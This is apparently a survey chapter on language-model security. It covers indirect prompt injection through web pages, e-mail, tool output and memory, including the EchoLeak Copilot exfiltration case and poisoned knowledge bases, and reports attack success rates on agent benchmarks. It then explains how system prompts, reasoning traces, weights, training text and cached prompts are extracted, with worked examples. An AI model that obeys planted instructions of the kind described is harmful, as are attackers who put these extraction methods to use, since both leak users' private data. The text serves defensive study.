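Until 2023, most work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could attack by hiding instructions in content the model retrieves, which they named indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Bing's chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. The researchers compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code. The attack takes little skill, since the attacker writes ordinary language and needs to know almost nothing about the model.

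### Where the text gets in

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post a comment or a job advertisement | A search or browsing tool fetches it, sometimes with text that the browser never displays |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant summarises the inbox, or retrieves the message to answer a question |
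| Document or code repository | Whoever supplied or edited the file | The user opens it, or a coding agent reads it before starting work |
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose text the company indexes | A search step selects it because it resembles the question |
| Tool description or output | The tool's supplier, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | The description enters the context with each request, even if the model never calls the tool |
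| Long-term memory | Any of these people, once the model has saved a note of their text | The application loads the note into later conversations |

Coding agents are especially exposed because they look for instructions in the files they open. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack through AGENTS.md, a file where projects leave guidance for such agents. Memory is the hardest entry point to clean up, because deleting the original page doesn't delete the note the agent saved from it. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of persistence. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July.

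### Why the harm depends on permissions

If a planted ticket influences the help-desk assistant, the harm depends on what the assistant and the software around it can do. If the assistant can only write text, the worst result is a wrong answer, which might still be serious if it gives a fraudster's phone number as the support line. If the employee's software automatically loads images or links in the answer, the address it requests can carry private text out of the company. If the assistant can reset passwords, the attacker may get into an account. An assistant that both reads and sends e-mail could pass the instruction on to other people's assistants, as Greshake and colleagues warned. Injected text can also make a reasoning model waste tokens, which a later section covers.

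The user may not notice any of this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A planted message makes the assistant mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. A log of the tool calls would show what happened, but few people read those logs.

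### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, an attacker with no access to an organisation's Copilot could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an e-mail. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question for which its search step retrieved the e-mail, even if they never clicked on anything.

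The planted instructions then made Copilot put private data in a web address in its answer. The employee's software requested that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history, fetched files and messages, and preloaded details such as the user's name.

Microsoft had three safeguards in place: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser rule limiting the sites from which the page could load content. Aim Labs found a gap in each. The classifier's failure is the hardest to fix because business e-mail often contains legitimate instructions to its reader.

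Microsoft made the first partial fixes in April 2025 and the full fix in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It published the advisory on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images involved from incoming external content. This blocks one route for leaking data but doesn't make the model ignore a planted instruction. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context, which addresses the cause, but an assistant with this restriction can't answer questions about an e-mail from a customer.

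Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, where clicking a link sent the data out. He blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta".

### Attempts on the open web

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most are not attempts at theft. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, and found another 3,300 or so injections through internet-scanning services. Site operators had written four-fifths of the injections in the crawl themselves. Many wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or to expose automated visitors.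 About 1,500 of the injections from both sources were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such text. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. A developer who strips a page down to plain text to save tokens may therefore be removing cues that help the model resist these instructions.

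The count is a lower bound because the search looked for 3,963 known phrasings and would miss instructions worded like ordinary business correspondence. The crawl also contains no private e-mail. Google searched several versions of the same public archive and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and experiments. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute figure and describes the attempts as unsophisticated.

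More profitable attempts have since appeared. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

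### Poisoned knowledge bases

An attacker can also corrupt an answer by planting false facts, without giving the model any instruction. PoisonedRAG (2024), the best-known demonstration, reports that adding five false texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of documents produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search step to select it, and also support the false answer. The size of the knowledge base gave little protection, since the planted texts competed only with passages on the same subject. If an application retrieves five passages, all five can be planted texts.

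The models in that experiment are obsolete, but training a model to ignore planted commands does not solve this problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections that give an agent a different task from those that give it false content while it does the right task. The falling attack rates of 2026 are mostly for the first kind. A retrieval application is meant to rely on its documents, so a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly can still repeat false information planted in those documents.

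RobustRAG, a 2024 defence, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so two false passages among ten cannot affect how the model reads the other eight. This works only while false passages are a small minority. It also does badly on questions whose answer is spread across several documents or appears in only one. Controlling who can add text to the index is simpler, but a help desk that accepts tickets from the public cannot do that completely.

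### How often attacks succeed in 2026

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, places an agent in simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack applications. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task in the benchmark. AgentDojo measures separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's, since both can happen in the same run.

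Current models resist its fixed attacks fairly well. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro followed fewer than 10% of them without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When AutoDojo generated new attacks for the same tasks, they got past the filter 8.2% of the time. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. In the banking tasks, AutoDojo's attacks on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 66.7% when the user had left the agent to decide what to do.

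Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. Every model failed at least sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers often do not. Gray Swan later selected 1,804 of the attacks that transferred well between models and ran them against newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

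| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, so the full products may do better. But the contestants developed the attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out the models they targeted directly, because those usually score worse, and someone who tailored attacks to Fable 5.1 would probably achieve a success rate above 1%. The rate also depends a good deal on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, on an earlier version of the benchmark with fewer attacks. It also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

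OpenAI's persistent automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the competition, compared with 13% for human testers. In OpenAI's own tests of the later GPT-5.6 models, indirect injection had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much higher average, with 19.6% of attacks succeeding across a group that included models as old as Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5-Nano only 8.4%. By contrast, Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by e-mail to extract a secret from an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. Its prompt included an instruction never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an e-mail.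 Such results are encouraging, but Anthropic points out that an attacker who finds a working message can send it to thousands of inboxes.

### Helping the model tell instructions from data

Developers can train a model to rank its instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, introduced in 2024, trains a model to follow the higher-ranking text when two parts of the context conflict. StruQ uses reserved separators to mark which part of a prompt is the instruction and which is data, and removes any copies of the separators from incoming text. Its training examples include commands planted in the data, paired with answers that ignore them. For each prompt containing a planted command, SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that serves the user over one that obeys the command.

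These methods require access to the weights, so customers of a public API depend on the provider to apply them. Any developer can use spotlighting, however. The developer puts delimiters around outside text, marks every word of it, or encodes it, then tells the model to treat anything in that form only as data. Khodayari and colleagues' results with page structure suggest that such cues help, but the model can still ignore them.

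Training doesn't give a guarantee either. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition broke Meta's SecAlign-70B, among other models. Users also often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps in a manual. The model then has to judge which instructions the user meant it to follow, and a clever attacker can exploit that judgement. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

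### Restricting what the agent can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction and to limit the consequences. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models, neither of which needs retraining. The planner alone decides what to do, without seeing tool results, and a quarantined model reads those results. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and the system checks each tool call according to where its data came from.

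Suppose that an employee asks the help desk to send the VPN guide to the address given in ticket 4417.

1. The planner sees the request and the available tools. It writes a program to fetch the ticket, extract an e-mail address, fetch the guide and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the ticket and labels its text as coming from outside the company.
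3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an address from it.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the ticket and checks the company's rules for sending mail. The guide is public, so it may go to an outside address, and the interpreter sends it. With an internal document, it would refuse or ask the employee to confirm.

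An instruction in the ticket to also send the staff directory has no effect, because the program has no step that does this. The ticket's author can still supply somebody else's address, so the check in the last step is still needed.

CaMeL cannot handle a request such as "read ticket 4417 and do whatever it needs", because the planner would have to write the steps without knowing what the ticket contains. Debugging and open-ended web browsing pose the same problem, since each result determines the next action. Letting the planner read the results would solve this, but would also expose it to injected instructions. CaMeL doesn't prevent false answers either, because a planted falsehood can reach a summary without triggering a forbidden tool call. Somebody also has to write the rules for tool calls, and if these are too strict, employees will get so many confirmation requests that they stop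 reading them.

Progent, another design from 2025, is easier to add to an existing agent. The agent still reads everything, but fixed rules outside the model limit which tools it may call and with what arguments. The help desk could allow password resets only for the employee who is logged in, which would block a planted request to reset the director's password. Such rules are weaker when an attacker can misuse a permitted action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the same weakness in sandboxes, which limit the resources a program can use. If a sandboxed agent may send e-mail, an injected instruction can make it send private data in a plausible message.

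A simpler precaution, based on Willison's trifecta, is to make sure that no agent has all three elements at once. The company could use one agent that reads outsiders' tickets but cannot access personnel files, and another that searches those files but cannot read outside text or send anything. This limits the damage even if the model follows every planted instruction, as long as the first agent cannot pass its text to the second.

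Coding agents are difficult to divide in this way, because they often need private code, outside documentation and a network connection for the same job. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore scans tool results for injected instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. These detectors are learned and, unlike fixed rules, can make mistakes, but they let the agent choose its next step after reading the last result.

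## Extracting models and data through queries

A model's ordinary answers can reveal the developer's system prompt, passages of training text or details of the model's design, even to a customer who cannot access the underlying files. A customer can also use a large collection of answers to train a rival model in the same skills. How much a customer can learn depends on whether the interface returns text alone, text with log-probabilities, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

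### System prompts and model identity

The system prompt is in the same token sequence as the user's question, so a model can repeat it as easily as any other text. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested 11 models and found that simple requests often extracted the prompt. An attacker can't check the result against the real prompt, so the paper compared the results of several attempts. A made-up prompt tends to differ each time, whereas a real one comes back in much the same words. The paper also tested a filter that blocked answers sharing a run of words with the prompt, but it missed copies that the model had translated or otherwise transformed.

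Those models are obsolete, but developers in 2026 should still assume that users can read the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chat applications. The company with the help desk should keep passwords out of the prompt and enforce access rules in software, so that a leak reveals only the wording of its instructions.

An attacker can also identify the model behind an application from the text it produces. LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in 2025, sends a few questions that models tend to answer differently, then uses a trained classifier to compare the answers. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when an unknown system prompt affected the answers. An attacker who knows the model can choose a jailbreak that suits it. The classifier needs sample answers from each new release,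 but anyone with access to the release can collect them.

### Copying a model by training on its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same from outside by sending prompts x, saving the answers y and adjusting its own model q to reduce

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

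where the sum covers every token of every saved answer. In other words, the student learns to predict the teacher's next token. This requires only text.

In 2023, training on a model's answers seemed a poor way to copy it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested open models of up to 13 billion parameters that had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these imitation models were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the training had closed little of the gap in ability between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

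Competitors now start with much stronger models and can collect far more answers on the tasks that matter to them, which is where the 2023 students did improve. They also want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a reasoning model produces, because these can teach a student how to reach an answer as well as what the answer looks like. DeepSeek demonstrated this publicly in January 2025 by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with its own R1 model. The smaller models became much better at competition mathematics.

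The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes reasoning traces as a prime target in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in a comparison by OpenAI, student models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries. The 2023 finding therefore still applies to small collections of chat answers, but it's no longer a good reason to dismiss large-scale copying.

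### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. The later figures in the table come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
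|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
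| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

A single request from one of these campaigns can look like normal work, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

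The companies mostly used relays, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A company may not need to send any queries itself. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. If a company moves its help desk to a cheap relay, its employees' questions may therefore become someone's training data.

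OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July, manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI had already made allegations about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Google described frequent extraction attempts against Gemini by commercially motivated actors but named no group, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

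The evidence for these claims varies in strength. A provider can count requests in its own logs, although outsiders can't check the count. It has to infer which company sent the requests, and it is even harder to establish what that company did with the answers. Neither of Anthropic's reports measures how much the answers improved any particular rival's model.

The US government has gone further than the companies. In a joint advisory in September about the copying of American models, the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI (2026) described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two American models came out after that period, and R1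 came out in January 2025.

They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and says Zhipu gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards. In July, when US officials were already making claims about K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude extensively, but the published evidence doesn't show how much this contributed to K3.

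*Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the accused companies had not responded by 20 July. China's Ministry of Commerce has replied, calling the advisory's claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its general defence of distillation doesn't address the points in dispute, which are permission, fake accounts and the forwarding of customers' data.

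American lawmakers and companies have begun to respond together. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see these moves as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

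### Making copying harder

Providers now try to keep the most useful text, the model's reasoning, from callers. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new API accounts from changing the text before that reasoning in a conversation. OpenAI's API drops earlier reasoning if the caller edits a message before it, and classifiers check tool calls for leaked reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

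Early results from real traffic are also good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. That estimate can only cover harvesting that Anthropic recognises. Even a 99 percent cut in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1. However, exchanges without the original reasoning are less useful.

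Hiding reasoning also harms honest customers, who pay for tokens they can't read. O’Shei objects that traces are often the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong, so an operator who can't read them may stop the agent too late. Classifiers can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may still have to pay for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

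Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Verification makes fake accounts harder to create, but someone can still use an API key stolen from a legitimate customer until the provider notices the change in use. Sharing information between providers helps because a campaign that looks modest on each service may be very large overall.

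A more aggressive defence, which the US agencies recommend, is to subtly degrade the answers given to suspected distillers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to alter reasoning traces so that a student model learns poorly from them. The alterations have to be hard to notice because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies already check the quality of harvested answers for such countermeasures. If the provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer pays for a deliberately worse answer and has no way of knowing. That would violate service integrity, so a visible refusal is preferable unless the evidence of copying is very strong.

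Little independent evidence exists on any of this. Across the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate that they tested attacks.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a common design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green" fraction γ of the vocabulary at each step. The engine makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts g green tokens among T and calculates

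z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If γ is 0.5, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 gives z ≈ 4.2, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 ordinary texts.

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this when as little as 5% of a student's training text carried the watermark. Such a test could give a provider evidence beyond its own logs to support an accusation. It wouldn't prove who queried the model, because the student might have picked up the pattern from watermarked text that other people posted online.

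Attackers can remove watermarks or forge them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how substituting words, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back weakens the watermark. A company that rewrites harvested answers before training on them may weaken it unintentionally. Forgery, or spoofing, means putting the watermark in text the provider didn't generate, so that the text appears to be the provider's. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reported that an attacker could spend under $50 on queries and learn enough about several leading designs to forge or remove their watermarks more than 80% of the time. Newer designs make this harder, but watermarks are still better suited to tracing careless copying than to settling a dispute with a determined opponent.

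### Memorised training data

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, especially text that appeared many times. Safety training may hide this ability without removing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an odd kind of request that made ChatGPT abandon its usual chat behaviour and output passages of its training data, including personal details. The team recovered over 10,000 distinct examples with $200 of queries and confirmed them by searching a large collection of web text. OpenAI later restricted that kind of request.

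Later models were also vulnerable. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four services from 2025 by giving each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers jailbroke it. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and the researchers recovered only 4.0%.

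Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages don't describe the services of late 2026, but they show that the provider's safeguards matter a great deal. A famous novel is an extreme case because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A private e-mail that appeared once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. At inference, a provider can compare each answer with an index of protected text and block long matches. This filter stops exact copies but may miss translations or slightly altered copies. Only a party that has the protected text can build the index.

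### What token probabilities reveal

Log-probabilities give an attacker precise numbers to calculate with. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to recover part of the weights of commercial models.

Just before a model chooses a token, it represents the whole context as a hidden state g, a list of h numbers. It multiplies g by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits, z = Wg. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width h. For example, LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

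Suppose that a tiny model has four tokens, a hidden width of two and this matrix:

```
      1    0
W =   0    1
      1    1
      2   −1
```

Three prompts produce these hidden states and logits:

| Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third list equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also produce a combination of the first two lists. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore two, which equals the hidden width. With a real model of hidden width h, the attacker needs slightly more than h prompts to see the rank stop growing.

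The lists also reveal W, up to a transformation. The first two lists, placed side by side as columns, form a matrix WG, where G contains the two secret hidden states. The attacker can't work out G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g would give the same logits. But WG shares some properties with W, whatever G is. In this example, the third row of both matrices is the sum of the first two.

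Computers round numbers, so real logits never fit this pattern exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the point where the remaining variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding errors. This gave the width to within one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

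Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but they also let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and callers could combine the two features to reconstruct the log-probabilities of all tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes using this method, with OpenAI's permission, to recover the whole last layer of ada and babbage for under $20, which showed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and the paper estimates that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

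OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can do this by hiding how callers' adjustments affect the reported probabilities. Those models are obsolete, but the algebra applies to any current model whose vocabulary is larger than its hidden width, so protection depends on the interface. The loss would still be limited, because the method extracts only the last layer. In the LLaMA example, that layer contains about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model.

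Probabilities can also expose a hidden prompt, because every word of the prompt slightly affects them. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B, and it recovered 27% of them exactly. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues used the low rank of the logits to store the probabilities compactly, which raised exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one test. Withholding log-probabilities is an easy defence against both kinds of attack, but it hurts honest developers who use them to judge how confident a model is.

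### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. Researchers often score such methods by the chance that a random training text ranks above a random one from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5.

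On pretraining data, most membership inference methods barely beat random guessing (an AUC of 0.5). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested them on open models of up to 12 billion parameters and gave two main reasons for the weak results. A model usually sees each text only about once among hundreds of billions of tokens, so one text leaves little trace. Outside texts also often share phrases or whole passages with the training data, which makes it unclear what counts as a member. Some earlier successes came from comparing training texts with outside texts written after the model's training ended, so those tests may only have detected the difference in dates.

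Stronger tests do somewhat better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) trained many comparison models with and without particular texts. Its scores still stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and training that many models at the scale of a 2026 frontier model would be extremely expensive. Membership inference is therefore weak evidence of whether a company trained on a particular article. The low scores don't show that models memorise nothing, since a text that a model can recite at length was almost certainly in its training data in some form.

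Fine-tuning data is more exposed. If the company fine-tunes its help-desk model on a few thousand old tickets, the model may see each ticket several times. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. During training, the developer caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure A must satisfy

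Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where a smaller ε means more privacy and δ is a very small allowance for failure. This limits membership inference directly. If an attacker accepts wrongly flagging 1% of outside records, ε = 1 means that they can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the training records. With ε = 8, the same formula allows nearly all of them, although actual attacks may do far worse than that.

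The differential privacy guarantee covers single records, so a password that appears in 50 tickets gets much weaker protection. More noise tends to make the fine-tuned model less useful, particularly when there are few training examples. Differential privacy in training also does not protect tickets that the application retrieves and puts in the prompt. Removing passwords and personal details before fine-tuning is cheaper, and the company should do that first.

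### What embeddings reveal

An embedding interface returns hundreds or thousands of numbers for each text, which makes the model behind it easy to copy. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained local models on texts paired with embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere. For about $200, they produced models that searched documents nearly as well as the commercial ones. A provider can't withhold the embeddings, because they are the product. It can limit queries and watch for customers who embed huge collections of unrelated text, although a business indexing a large archive may look much the same.

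Companies sometimes add a private last layer to a public encoder. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted such a layer. The attacker can run the public encoder to calculate the hidden states, so there is no unknown G, and enough logits determine the layer's weights W exactly. Returning only the chosen label makes extraction much harder.

Someone who obtains stored embeddings may also be able to reconstruct the original texts, so a company should protect an embedding index of its tickets as carefully as the tickets themselves.

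## Leaks between customers who share caches and batches

Providers save a lot of computation by reusing cached work across requests and running requests from different customers in the same batch. This sharing affects how long a request takes and sometimes what it returns, so a customer can learn about other people's requests by observing only their own.

### What a cache hit gives away

Prefix caching lets an engine skip prefill for any opening text whose keys and values it has already stored. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the time saved on a seven-billion-parameter model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine processed the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when it found the opening in the cache. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Longer openings therefore make a cache hit easier to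 detect from timing. Some APIs make timing unnecessary, because each response includes the number of input tokens that came from the cache.

Suppose a rival has obtained what looks like the help desk's confidential system prompt and shares a cache with the help desk. If the rival's first request containing that text gets a hit, somebody else has recently sent exactly the same text, so the leaked prompt is genuine and in use. The rival can check in the same way whether someone has recently sent a particular contract or medical record, if the document is long enough to cache and comes at the start of the prompt. The hit doesn't identify the sender, but the rival may be able to guess who it was if only a few customers share the cache.

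Working out unknown text that follows a known opening is much harder. vLLM matches whole blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker learns nothing from getting half a block right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. Addagada points out that forms are far more exposed. If a bank's application puts each customer's account number into the same fixed sentence, only the number is unknown, and an eight-digit number has 10⁸ possible values. Checking whether one particular account is in the cache takes a single request. Larger blocks protect free text but don't prevent this check.

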